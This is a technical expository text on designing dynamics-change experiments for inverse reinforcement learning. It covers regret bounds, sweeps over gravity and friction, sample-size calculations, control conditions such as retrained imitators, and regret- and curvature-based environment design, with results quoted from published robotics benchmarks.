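In a walking robot, some changes have no effect until they reach a threshold. Suppose a leg leans 22 degrees from the vertical when its foot lands, and pushes along its own length. The foot then pushes sideways on the ground with 0.40 times its downward force, so it slips if the coefficient of friction is below 0.40. Reducing the coefficient from 1.0 to 0.5 changes nothing. At 0.3 the old stride slips, but a shorter one, with the leg at 11 degrees, does not slip because it needs only 0.19. The change is useful when the coefficient is between 0.19 and 0.40, because the robot then has to take shorter steps.

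Gravity limits walking speed. A walking body moves in an arc over the planted foot, and only its weight keeps it on that arc, because the foot can't pull on the ground. If the leg is straight and has length L, the speed v must satisfy v² ≤ gL, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With legs 0.9 metres long, the limit is about 3.0 metres per second in normal gravity and 2.1 in half gravity. An expert that walks at 2.5 metres per second can keep its gait only while gravity stays above 71% of normal. In weaker gravity the robot has to slow down or run, and running is better if the reward is for speed.

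A copied policy may fail well before gravity falls that far, because its torques no longer suit the robot's weight. At 80% of normal gravity, for example, the robot can still walk the old way with different torques. As with the long-legged ant, a policy retrained to repeat the expert's movement could then score as well as one retrained on the true reward. Only a change strong enough to make another gait better would distinguish those two policies.

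### A bound for small changes

For small changes, the experimenter can calculate an upper bound on the regret without running anything. The calculation uses the change's total variation ε, which is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the old and new dynamics give to any set of next states. If ε is 0.01, the probability of any outcome of any action changes by at most one percentage point.

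The first step needs a lemma about a policy's occupancy from *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026). Occupancy is the share of time the policy spends in each state, with later times counting for less.

1. If the policy stays the same and the dynamics shift by at most ε, its occupancy shifts by at most γε/(1 − γ) in total variation.
2. The return is the average reward under the occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the policy's return therefore changes by at most B = γεR_max/(1 − γ)².
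3. Take the best policy for the target environment. In the source environment it would earn at least its target return minus B. The expert was optimal there, so it earned at least as much.
4. When the expert's policy moves to the target, it loses at most another B.

Adding the two losses gives

regret of the frozen copy ≤ 2γεR_max/(1 − γ)²

for a copy that reproduces the expert exactly. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1.8 R_max, out of a largest possible return of 10 R_max. With γ = 0.99, it is 198 R_max out of a possible 100 R_max, which says nothing. A more careful argument uses the fact that an old run and a new one can match step by step until a first divergence, and that after it they differ by at most R_max per step. This lowers the figure to 99.5 R_max, which is no more help. Robot experiments commonly use a γ of about 0.99, so their designers have to measure the regret.

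Where the bound applies, it can show that a change is too small, but not that it is large enough. At γ = 0.9, a designer who wants a regret of at least 2 R_max needs an ε of at least 0.011. On the slightly slippery route at the fork, where moves succeeded with probability 0.8, ε was 0.2 but the regret was still zero.

A further difficulty is that most physics simulators are deterministic. The same state and action always lead to the same next state, so any change in gravity that alters the next state makes ε equal to 1, whether gravity changes by half or by a thousandth. The bound is informative only if the dynamics include noise. Suppose random bumps change a robot's vertical speed in every 0.01-second step, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. A 5% change in gravity changes the speed of a falling body by 0.005 metres per second per step, so ε is about 0.02. At γ = 0.9, the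 regret is then at most about 3.5 R_max.

### Sweeping the strength

To measure the regret, the experimenter runs the frozen expert and an oracle at a series of strengths and plots both scores. Using the expert's own policy keeps imitation errors out of the result. A strength is useful if the expert's score has clearly fallen and the oracle's hasn't. The change is too mild if the two scores stay close together, but if both have collapsed, the task may have become impossible.

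The sweep should change one factor at a time, both up and down, because the direction that hurts performance depends on the task. *PiHand* (2026), a paper on training simulated hands to manipulate objects, reports that higher surface friction made grasping easier for all three methods it compared. Higher friction inside a robot's joints has the opposite effect, because the motors have to overcome it.

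The strengths also need to be close enough together to show where the curves diverge. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the ODRL benchmark, which multiplies gravity or friction by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5. Each change takes one edit to the simulator's file, such as setting vertical acceleration to −4.905 for half gravity on Half-Cheetah. But the only setting between 0.5 and 2 is the source itself, so these tests can't distinguish a policy that starts to fail at 0.9 times normal gravity from one that starts to fail at 0.6.

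Running a frozen policy takes little compute and training an oracle takes much more, so it makes sense to run the policy at many strengths and train oracles at only a few, around the strength where the policy starts to fail. If an oracle scores below the frozen policy, its training didn't find the best policy, because the best attainable score must be at least as high as any score already reached. The experimenter should then use the higher of the two scores as the estimate of what is attainable.

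The experimenter should choose the strength before looking at any score from the learned reward, then repeat the comparison at that strength with new training runs. If 45 strengths are tested with a 5% false-alarm rate, about two would be flagged by chance even if the copy lost nothing at any strength.

### How many training runs the comparison needs

The number of runs depends on the gap between the two average scores, Δ, and on how much scores vary between training runs, given by their standard deviation σ. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, each arm needs about

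n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ²

training runs, each with its own random seed. Testing one trained policy in a hundred episodes gives a better estimate of that policy's score, but it still counts as one run. When n is small, the experimenter also has to estimate σ from very few runs, and the usual t-test then needs one or two more. The table includes this correction.

| Gap between the averages | Training runs in each arm |
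|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 4 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6 |
| 1 standard deviation | 17 |
| Half a standard deviation | 64 |

Suppose the oracle averages 3,600 points, copies average 2,600, and both have a standard deviation of 500. Six runs of each are enough to show that copies score worse than the oracle under the change. A recovered reward that closes half the gap would average 3,100, one standard deviation from either, so distinguishing it from both takes 17 runs of each. An experimenter limited to five or six runs should look for a strength of change that produces a much larger gap between the oracle and the copies.

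Scores can vary widely under strong physical changes. *MOBODY* (2025) reports normalised scores for eight methods on Half-Cheetah, averaged over three seeds. These methods learn to act under the changed dynamics, so their scores show how much training runs can vary, not how a frozen copy would perform. At five times normal gravity, the methods' averages ranged from −2.33 to 83.05, and one method averaged 44.00 with a standard deviation of 23.13. If both arms of a comparison varied that much, detecting a 20-point gap would take about 21 runs in each arm.

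The same scores show that the strongest change isn't necessarily the best choice. At a tenth of normal gravity, the highest average score was only 32.94. The methods may have learned poorly from their data, or fast running may be impossible in such weak gravity. Training an oracle at that gravity would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Gravity and mass in RIME's tests

The most detailed published sweep for imitation is by Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*. To show why their method, RIME, learns from several environments, they also trained a version of GAIL in one environment at a time and ran it, without retraining, with gravity or mass set from 10% to 230% of normal in steps of 5%.

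They also trained experts at a few of these strengths, and these can serve as oracles.

| Expert trained and tested with | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Normal gravity and mass | 3817.7 | 4136.5 |
| 50% gravity | 3717.0 | 3618.8 |
| 150% gravity | 3620.1 | 4182.6 |
| 50% mass | 4415.7 | 4255.3 |
| 150% mass | 3442.0 | 4399.8 |

With the right training, both robots do almost as well at all these strengths as they did before the change. The largest drop is 12.5%, for the ant in half gravity, so nearly everything a frozen copy loses beyond that is regret.

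On Hopper, a one-legged robot, Chae and colleagues found that a copied policy trained at one gravity worked only in a very narrow range around it. This is probably because gravity changes how long each hop lasts. A hop that leaves the ground at 1 metre per second lasts 0.20 seconds in normal gravity, 0.41 seconds in half gravity and 0.14 seconds at 150%. If the leg swings forward on the old schedule, it is in the wrong place when the robot lands, and the robot has no other leg to stop it falling. A copied policy trained at 50% gravity and tested at 150%, or the reverse, therefore performs badly enough for the test to distinguish it from a recovered reward.

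Chae and colleagues describe the four-legged ant as mildly sensitive to gravity. Its copied policies also did well only near the gravity they had trained in, but an experimenter would have to measure the gap before relying on it.

The same percentage change can have a much stronger effect when applied to gravity than to mass. Chae and colleagues used behavioural cloning to train a policy on demonstrations from simulated ants, with either mass or gravity set to 50%, 100% and 150% of normal, and tested it across that range. The policy's lowest score was 3740.1 when mass varied, not far below the experts, but 1129.2 when gravity varied.

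RIME copies a policy without recovering a reward, yet it can still score well when the dynamics change. Trained on ants at 50% and 150% mass, it averaged 4554.5 at masses between those two and never fell below 4417.5, which is more than any of the ant experts scored in the table. No test within that range could distinguish it from a learner that had recovered the reward. On Hopper with varying gravity, RIME's lowest score was 2332.4, at least 1,280 points below the experts, so that test might still distinguish them.

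Agrawal and colleagues train more robust copies using data from only one environment. They fit the policy to the expert's actions under the worst distribution of states within the distance their lemma allows, and report large gains over ordinary imitation when the dynamics change. A change in gravity or friction that is strong enough to make an ordinary copy fail may therefore be too weak to make a copy trained this way fail.

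### Subtle changes in MAGICAL

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of tasks in which a small robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around a flat workspace. One test variant, Dynamics, subtly randomises friction and motor force at the start of each episode. Another, Layout, keeps the physics the same but puts the robot and the objects in new places. Scores range from 0 for doing nothing to 1 for a perfect demonstration. Each score is an average over five training runs.

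| Task | GAIL: original | GAIL: Dynamics | GAIL: Layout | BC: original | BC: Dynamics | BC: Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive into a marked region | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Push blocks of the right colour into a region | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Find a block's duplicate | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Push out the block of the wrong colour | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

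GAIL's policies lost at most 0.05 on any of the benchmark's eight tasks under the Dynamics variant, and BC's lost at most 0.12. These drops are too small for the test to tell a recovered reward from a copied policy. On the last task in the table, Toyer and colleagues saw agents drive through much the same forward arc wherever they started. GAIL still scored 0.96 there with the altered physics, so a memorised movement had survived the change. The high scores therefore show only that the policies are robust.

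Some differences are also too small for five runs to establish. On the colour-matching task, BC's score fell from 0.77 to 0.68, with standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.08. Detecting a drop that size between independent groups would take about 15 runs in each. Toyer and colleagues tested the same trained policies in both variants, so comparing each policy's two scores could take fewer runs.

An experimenter could learn more from such a variant by recording the friction and motor force drawn for each run. Plotting the score against these values would give a sweep over strengths, and show whether the copy fails at a few strengths in a way the average doesn't reveal.

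### Heavier objects and stiffer joints

In manipulation, the mass of the object often matters more than friction. *PiHand* tested three policies with objects four times as heavy as in training. The policy trained with the paper's own method lost 11.7% of its success rate, and the other two lost 52.8% and 67.2%. *PiHand* gives no oracle for this test, but its best policy can partly substitute for one. That policy had the highest success rate under every change, so the heavier objects were still manageable and the other two policies had positive regret. Fourfold mass is therefore a promising strength for exposing those two, though the results come from a single seed. The best policy's small loss shows only that it was robust.

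*IMPACT*, the study with the dumbbells, reports a similar contrast in simulation. An imitation policy trained with a 0.2 kg object succeeded less often as the object became heavier. A policy also trained only with the 0.2 kg object, but using the paper's load-compensating controller, kept a high success rate over the whole range of masses and outperformed a policy trained on demonstrations with objects from 0.1 to 8 kg. Changing the object's mass can therefore expose a plain copied policy, but is unlikely to expose one whose controller compensates for the load.

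The simplest copy replays the recorded demonstration. *APEX* (2026) tested direct replay against a method that adapts the execution, on a task where a robot arm inserts a peg. Replay became substantially worse as joint friction rose, so the strongest friction tested was enough to affect this kind of copy. The paper also varied the armature, the inertia of the motors' own rotating parts. Across the range tested, replay succeeded in only 20–23% of attempts, compared with 80–90% for the adaptive method.

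That large gap is weak evidence about the effect of armature, because the experiment used a controller setting at which replay was already unreliable, and replay's success rate hardly moved as the armature changed. Villin and colleagues point out that a robotics lab can easily vary mass or friction. When a sweep barely changes the success rate, as here, the experimenter can therefore try another factor before training any rewards.

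## Which controls does the comparison need?

The re-optimised policy learns from a reward and the frozen copy from demonstrations, but only the re-optimised policy also practises in the target environment, often for millions of steps. When it scores higher, practice alone may be the reason. At the fork with reversed arrow actions, for example, a learner that had memorised the short route would get back on it with practice, even if it had learned nothing about what lies at the end.

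### An imitator that trains in the target

The experimenter can add an imitator that also trains in the target environment, to separate the effect of practice there from the effect of knowing the goal. It starts from random weights, and its training signal is how closely its runs resemble the source demonstrations. It should have the same training algorithm, number of steps and number of seeds as the re-optimised policy. If the experimenter tunes either policy on target scores, the other needs the same tuning.

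| Training signal | No practice in the target | Practice in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to the demonstrations | Frozen copy | Retrained imitator |
| Learned reward | Learner's policy from the source | Re-optimised policy |

The difference between the columns measures the effect of practice. When they get equal practice, the retrained imitator and the re-optimised policy differ only in their training signal. Fu et al., Hoshino et al., Ni et al. and Zhang et al. compared re-optimised policies only with frozen copies, so their maze and ant results combine the effects of practice and training signal.

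How much practice could explain depends on the change in dynamics. Hoshino and colleagues' long-legged ant ran the same way as the ordinary one, so practice could explain all of the roughly 2,000 points by which OPIRL beat the frozen copies. Their ant with shortened front legs had to turn round, so practice at the old gait is a much weaker explanation for its result.

The retrained imitator keeps the demonstrations, and its training signal adapts to what it does in the target, while the learned reward stays fixed. These advantages make beating it stronger evidence of a recovered reward than beating a frozen copy. The policy re-optimised on the learned reward shouldn't see the demonstrations again, or it becomes partly an imitator itself. OPIRL, for instance, adds a behavioural-cloning loss to its policy training, and an experimenter should switch off any such loss in the target.

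### Old actions and old states

A retrained imitator can match the expert's state-action pairs, as GAIL does, or only the expert's states. When the arrows are reversed, it can't both press left at the fork, as the expert did, and visit the same cells as the expert. An imitator that matches only states presses right and takes the short route. Matching states is therefore the more demanding control when the change affects what the actions do.

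| Change | Repeating the old actions | Repeating the old sequence of states |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow actions reversed at the fork | Penalty of 6 instead of 4 | Possible, and still best |
| All four of the ant's legs doubled in length | Fails | Nearly possible, and still a good gait |
| Gap moved to the other end of the wall | Fails | Impossible |
| Ant's front legs shortened | Fails | Impossible |
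| Second gap opened in the middle of the wall | 10 steps instead of 4 | 10 steps instead of 4 |
| Mud that delayed the expert dries out | Still best | Possible, but slow |

In the last row, the expert crosses a patch of mud and gets stuck there for 20 steps on average. Once the mud dries, the old actions carry the agent straight across. An imitator that matches states learns to stand on the dry patch, because the expert spent so long there. An IRL method can avoid this mistake by attributing the delay to the mud rather than to a reward for being in it. This change can therefore detect a learner that copied where the expert spent its time, but not one that copied the expert's actions, since the frozen copy has no regret here.

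Blocking the old route doesn't always stop a state-matching imitator from reaching the goal. In the seven-by-five room, suppose every run lasts 50 steps, and the expert spends 10 on the way to the goal and the other 40 there. After the gap moves to the right, an agent that takes the new route shares the start cell and the 40 steps at the goal with the expert, an overlap of 82%. An agent that waits below the old gap has an overlap of only 10%. The imitator therefore goes round the wall, although it has learned only where the expert spent most of its time.

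If the demonstrations end on arrival, the goal is just one of eleven cells the expert visited. The shortest new route then has an overlap of 18%, compared with 45% for wandering among the five familiar cells below the wall. A long detour through familiar cells on both sides would match even better, but it would take nearly all 50 steps. The imitator now scores badly whichever way it goes. Runs of equal length make an added constant harmless to a reward learner, but they also show a state-matching imitator where to go. The experimenter should therefore report how the demonstrations end.

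### Imitators built for changed dynamics

A plain imitator may also fail in the target because no policy there can reproduce the expert's states. A better control is a method designed for this problem, such as I2L, which Gangwani and Peng (2020) proposed in *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. According to Zhang and colleagues, GAIL and AIRL directly reduce the difference between the learner's behaviour and the expert's, whereas I2L introduces an intermediate distribution and has advantages when the expert and the imitator have different dynamics. An intermediate could, for example, consist of the learner's own runs that come closest to the expert's states. The learner can imitate these runs fully because their states and actions are feasible in the target.

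Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning*, train an imitator in the target on demonstrations from a single source environment, without any further access to that environment. Their method, DYNAIL, adds a term to the training signal that compares the two dynamics:

Φ = log T(s' | s, a) − log T'(s' | s, a)

Φ is negative for a transition that is less likely in the source than in the target, so the imitator loses reward for transitions the expert was unlikely to experience.

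1. The current policy runs in the target environment.
2. A discriminator learns to tell its state-action pairs from the expert's.
3. Two classifiers learn to tell source data from target data. One receives the state, the action and the next state, and the other only the state and the action.
4. The policy trains on the discriminator's usual reward plus η times Φ, where η sets the weight of the new term.

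The two classifiers make it possible to estimate Φ without knowing T or T'. The first classifier's log-odds reflect how much more likely the transition is in the source and how much more common the state-action pair is in the source data. The second classifier's log-odds reflect only how much more common the pair is, so subtracting them from the first's leaves Φ. If the dynamics are the same, Φ is zero and the method reduces to ordinary adversarial imitation.

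Suppose moves at the fork fail 1% of the time in the source, and a wall closes the left route in the target. Pushing left in the target always leaves the agent at the fork. This outcome has a probability of 0.01 in the source and 1 in the target, so each push has a Φ of log 0.01, about −4.6. Turning right works as before and has a Φ of zero. If η is large enough, the imitator therefore turns right, even though it hasn't inferred that the goal lies beyond the wall.

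Going round a wall therefore does not prove that a reward was recovered, and the re-optimised policy should do better than an imitator of this kind. Liu and colleagues illustrate their problem with an obstacle between the start and the goal, and they report better results than existing imitation methods on high-dimensional control tasks. Their bound on how far the learned behaviour can diverge from the expert's depends on the difference between the two dynamics only along the best target policy's behaviour.

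DYNAIL also has limits as a control. It assumes that every transition possible in the target was also possible in the source. A new wall breaks this assumption when the source is deterministic, because pushing against the wall leaves the agent at the fork, and that transition had zero probability in the source. Also, if the expert never turned right at the fork, the classifiers have no source data for that move, so their estimate of Φ there is an extrapolation.

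The arm without practice could include one of the robust copies that Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained from a single environment. If the re-optimised policy beats both a robust copy and a retrained imitator, its advantage is probably not due to extra practice or to comparison with a weak copy.

### Checking the reward in the source

If a method fails in the source environment, its failure in the target environment isn't evidence about transfer. Hoshino and colleagues reported scores on the ordinary ant for different numbers of demonstrations, averaged over five seeds.

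| Method | 1 demonstration | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| BC | −1133.0 | 4338.5 |
| DAC | 4742.1 | 5405.4 |
| AIRL | −44.0 | 21.7 |
| f-IRL | 3230.3 | 3006.2 |
| OPIRL | 4340.5 | 5063.1 |
| Expert | 4875.1 | 4875.1 |

With one demonstration, AIRL scored −44.0 on the unaltered ant and −42.8 on the ant with doubled legs, so the change of body can hardly explain the second score. Hoshino and colleagues attribute the poor results to the limit of one million environment steps. Zhang and colleagues regard an AIRL reward for the ant as fully learned only after nine million steps.

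The copied policy needs the same check. BC scored −1133.0 with one demonstration, so a frozen BC policy would have failed on even a mildly altered ant. With 16 demonstrations it came close to the expert, so its failure on a new body could be attributed to the change in dynamics.

Attempts to repeat AIRL have also failed. Ni and colleagues wrote a version that trains the policy with SAC. Despite much tuning, it reached 19% of the expert's return on Half-Cheetah and at most 1% on Hopper, Walker2d (a two-legged walker) and Ant, with 1, 4 or 16 demonstrations. They couldn't match Fu and colleagues' result on the disabled ant either, so they used the published score of 130.3 in their table. The comparison with f-IRL's 141.1 is therefore between runs by different groups. The number of demonstrations may differ too, since Ni and colleagues could not establish how many Fu and colleagues had used.

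AIRL can work with SAC despite these failures. Zhang and colleagues came close to expert performance with that combination on Hopper, Walker2d, Half-Cheetah and Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot. They collected a million steps of demonstrations for each robot and updated the policy several times for every discriminator update. A failed source check can therefore result from a poor implementation as easily as from a poor method.

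A stricter check uses the finished reward to train a fresh policy in the source environment. Ni and colleagues did this with rewards learned from one expert demonstration. On Half-Cheetah, the policy trained alongside AIRL's reward had reached 19% of the expert's return, but the fresh policy reached −3%. Fresh policies reached 96% with the reward from maximum-entropy IRL and 102% with f-IRL's. This check follows the same steps as re-optimisation in the target but keeps the source dynamics. If a fresh policy does well in the source environment and badly in the target, the change in dynamics is the likelier cause of the poor result.

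A reward can pass the source check and still be a copy of the expert's policy. The reward log π, which rebuilds that policy in any environment, passes easily. A reward with a mediocre source score can still transfer, as the state-only AIRL reward of Fu and colleagues did on the ant. The source check is most useful for interpreting a failure in the target environment.

### Learning the reward with PPO or SAC

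The algorithm that trains the policy can determine the outcome even when the demonstrations and the IRL method stay the same. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by learning AIRL rewards with either PPO or SAC and then re-optimising on each reward with either algorithm. PPO learns only from runs of the current policy, while SAC also reuses stored experience from earlier policies. They tried all four combinations on their three pairs of mazes and on two pairs of ants, with the same frozen, random and oracle arms. The source in both ant pairs was the ordinary ant, and the target had disabled legs in one pair and double-length legs in the other.

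Learning the reward with PPO and re-optimising with SAC, the best combination in the mazes, came close to the oracle on both altered ants too. Rewards learned with SAC did poorly in the target with either algorithm. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no table of scores, so readers can't calculate the share of the gap from it. Zhang and colleagues also tested rewards from five random points in the last million steps of source training, and these transferred well, as did the final reward. An adversarial reward keeps changing during training, so this check guards against a lucky stopping point.

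They give two explanations for SAC's poor rewards. The first concerns the entropy bonus in SAC's objective, which has a weight α. In their derivation, the reward learned with SAC is

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s')] − f(s) + γαE[log π(a' | s')]

where r is the true reward, f is a function of the state, and π is the expert's policy. The last term ties the reward to that policy and so to the source dynamics. With PPO this term is absent.

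The derivation assumes that the learner's objective includes the entropy bonus and the expert's doesn't. If the expert is soft-optimal with the same α, the same entropy term appears on both sides of the calculation and cancels, leaving only the shaping. Zhang and colleagues used experts trained with SAC in their own imitation tests. The extra term also vanishes if the expert always takes a single best action from a finite set, because that action has probability 1 and log π is zero. Ni and colleagues also used SAC to learn the f-IRL and maximum-entropy rewards that closed about half of the gap on the disabled ant, so the entropy bonus doesn't by itself prevent transfer.

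The second explanation, from Zhang and colleagues' later paper on random matrices, concerns stored experience. An algorithm can correct for data from an older policy by weighting each action by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to that under the old one. Suppose the new policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the old one chose each half the time. The weights are 1.8 and 0.2, with a variance of 0.64. If the policies are the same, every weight is 1 and the variance is zero. Zhang and colleagues argue that this variance makes SAC's updates unstable and spoils the reward.

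They derive the variance but do not measure it. Standard SAC doesn't use these weights in its value updates and instead takes the next action from the current policy. OPIRL also learns its reward from stored experience, yet in Hoshino and colleagues' tests that reward transferred well to the ant with shortened front legs.

A simpler possibility is that the SAC rewards were already unusable in the source. Zhang and colleagues show good imitation with SAC on four robots, but the maze and the ant are not among them, and the SAC versions of AIRL had failed on the ordinary ant in other work. Even good imitation wouldn't show that the rewards can train a new policy. SAC learns quickly, so the discriminator may be trained on too little clumsy behaviour to guide one, as McKinney and colleagues suspected for rewards learned from preferences. Training fresh policies in the source on both kinds of reward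 would test this. If the SAC rewards fail there too, the change in dynamics isn't the cause.

Which function the experimenter transfers also matters. The theorems are about the state-only part of AIRL's reward, g(s), but the algorithm in both papers transfers log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s) and depends on the action. When imitation is perfect, D is one half and this quantity is zero for every transition in the source. If the experiments followed the written algorithm, they tested a different reward from the one in the theorems.

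The PPO and SAC results are still useful to a test designer, whatever their cause. If transfer fails with one algorithm, that is weak evidence against an IRL method until transfer also fails with another. Each algorithm used in the target also needs its own oracle.

### What each pattern of results allows

In the table below, "high" for the oracle means it succeeds at the task. For the other arms in the target, "high" means the arm does not fall clearly short of the oracle, and "low" means it falls short by more than the variation between training runs can explain. The first column compares the fresh policy with the expert in the same way. The experimenter should set these thresholds before the runs and treat scores in between as undecided. If the random policy also scores high, the task is too easy for any of the conclusions to hold.

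| Fresh policy on the learned reward, source | Frozen copy, target | Retrained imitator, target | Re-optimised policy, target | Oracle, target | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Low | Low | Low | Low | None; the task may be impossible or the training too weak |
| Low | Low | Any | Low | High | None about transfer; the reward had already failed in the source |
| High | High | High | High | High | The change is too mild to separate a reward from a copy |
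| High | High | Low | High | High | The learner has not merely copied where the expert spent its time, but it may have copied the actions |
| High | High | Any | Low | High | The reward is wrong in the target, but not simply a copy of the old policy, which would have scored high |
| High | Low | High | High | High | Practice and the demonstrations are enough; success is no evidence of a recovered reward |
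| High | Low | High | Low | High | The demonstrations held enough information to succeed, but the learned reward did not preserve it |
| High | Low | Low | Low | High | The reward does not transfer; the agent's behaviour may show whether it favours the old actions or was undetermined in new states |
| Low | Low | Low | High | High | The reward transfers despite the poor source result; repeat the source runs, where training may have failed |
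| High | Low | Low | High | High | The learned reward supplies something about the goal that practice and imitation did not; this is the best evidence of recovery for this change |

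## Can the change be chosen by calculation?

In the maze and ant experiments, researchers chose each change by judgement and found out afterwards how much it could show. A computer could instead search many changes for the most revealing one. Published search methods solve the related problem of choosing environments for an expert to demonstrate in, so that a learner can infer the reward from few demonstrations. A test designer can reuse much of the calculation, but the best environment for a demonstration is often a poor one for a test.

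### Where candidate rewards disagree

An environment is informative if the rewards that still fit the evidence lead to different behaviour in it. Suppose two rewards remain at the fork, the true one and the faulty one that gives a penalty of 1.2 for each step on the right. The right route's total penalty is then 6 under the true reward and 7.2 under the faulty one. Making the left route slippery can distinguish the two rewards, but blocking it with a wall can't.

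*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) turns this idea into a procedure. Ng and Russell's condition gives a set of linear inequalities on the reward for each observed policy. The rewards that satisfy them form a convex region, and a demonstration in a new environment can rule out part of it. If the learner may choose any dynamics, it needs only a logarithmic number of environments to determine everything about the reward that affects behaviour. If it has to choose from a fixed list, a greedy rule that picks the most informative environment next is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

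*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives a version that works as a binary search. In every state but one, the expert can either stay forever or move to a reference state with a reward of 0. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and watches whether the expert stays. If the expert stays despite a penalty of 0.5, the state's own reward must be at least 0.5. Each demonstration covers all the states and halves the uncertainty about each state's reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations reduce the largest possible error from 1 to below 0.01, however many states there are. This proof varies the bonus and keeps the dynamics fixed, but a slightly more complex proof varies only the environment.

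The learner here tries to minimise the number of demonstrations. Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that can't choose its tasks and tries to minimise its mistakes, where a mistake is a task in which its policy falls short by more than a set tolerance ε. With d unknown reward values, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes. But if the same task keeps coming back, the learner needs only one demonstration to copy and never has to find the reward. A low mistake count can therefore result from repetitive tasks, just as a frozen copy can score highly because the change is too mild.

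### Choosing the environment with the highest regret

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, maximise regret. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards. For each environment T, it finds the policy π with the lowest average regret across those rewards, and then asks for a demonstration where even this policy does worst:

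max over T of min over π of E_R[J*_R(T) − J_R(π, T)]

Here J_R is the return under reward R, and E_R is the average over the distribution. Suppose the two rewards at the fork are equally likely. With a wall across the left route, going right is best under both, so the regret is zero. If moves on the left succeed with probability p, going left loses 4/p − 6 under one reward, and going right loses 7.2 − 4/p under the other. The two losses are equal at p ≈ 0.61, where either choice has an average regret of 0.3. The lowest achievable average regret is largest at this value, so the calculation selects it. It lies between the two switching points, 0.56 and 0.67.

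Kleine Buening and colleagues let the learner place obstacles in a small maze with three goals and strips of lava, then watch two demonstrations in each resulting maze. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and the lava. After three rounds in one fixed maze, it had found only the nearest goal, and it also missed some goals when the obstacles were placed randomly.

For robots, they replaced the exact distribution with a collection of AIRL rewards, each learned in a different environment. They created 20 possible environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing by changing gravity and body features or, in a continuous maze, adding walls. Every method received 50 demonstrations. They trained new policies on the learned rewards but ran the GAIL and BC policies without further training. They scaled scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100.

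| Method | Maze | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, environments chosen by regret | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| AIRL, environments chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| GAIL, frozen | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |
| BC, frozen | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Choosing environments by regret helped in the maze and probably on Swimmer. On Hopper and Half-Cheetah, random choice did about as well, with differences within the standard errors. Much of the improvement over a single environment therefore came from using several.

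The ten unseen environments are much better tests for some robots than for others. On Half-Cheetah, both frozen copies scored below a random policy, but on Swimmer they beat the expert's score of 100. The changes to Swimmer were too mild to distinguish a recovered reward from a copied policy, even though they were of the same kinds as the changes to Half-Cheetah.

### Curvature as a measure of information

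Villin and colleagues measure information without listing candidate rewards. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights θ, and that the expert is soft-optimal with a known amount of randomness. Let V*(θ) be the highest value attainable under given dynamics, counting both the return and the entropy bonus. Its first derivatives with respect to θ are the expert's expected totals of each feature over a run, which summarise its behaviour. Its second derivatives form the Hessian matrix H, which describes how strongly that behaviour responds to a small change in the reward.

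At the fork, suppose the only unknown is a bonus x for taking the right route. If the left route has 4 steps, the right has n, and the entropy bonus has a weight of 1, then

V*(x) = log(e⁻⁴ + eˣ⁻ⁿ)

The first derivative is the probability q of going right, and the second is q(1 − q). The table gives both for a true bonus of zero.

| Length of the right route | Probability of going right | Curvature | Demonstrations needed, relative to equal routes |
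|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 5 | 27% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 12% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.0025 | 101 |

The expert's choice reveals most about the bonus when the routes are equally good, because even a small bonus then changes that choice noticeably. If the fork had only one exit, the curvature would be zero and no number of demonstrations would reveal the bonus.

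With many unknown weights, the curvature can be high for some combinations of them and zero for others. It is zero for potential shaping and for rewards in states the agent can't reach. The remaining combinations form what Villin and colleagues call the identifiable subspace. This subspace depends on the dynamics but not on the true reward. Demonstrations in several environments together inform every combination that at least one of the environments identifies.

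To choose the next environment, the learner adds up the Hessians of the environments it has already used and calls the sum H_k. The information gain of a candidate with Hessian H is the largest eigenvalue of

H_k^(−1/2) H H_k^(−1/2)

where a generalised inverse handles any directions with zero curvature. The formula divides the new information by the old, direction by direction. Suppose earlier demonstrations supplied 100 units of information about one weight and 1 unit about another. An environment that adds 10 units about the well-known weight has a gain of 0.1, and one that adds 2 units about the other has a gain of 2. The learner should choose the latter, although it supplies less information in total.

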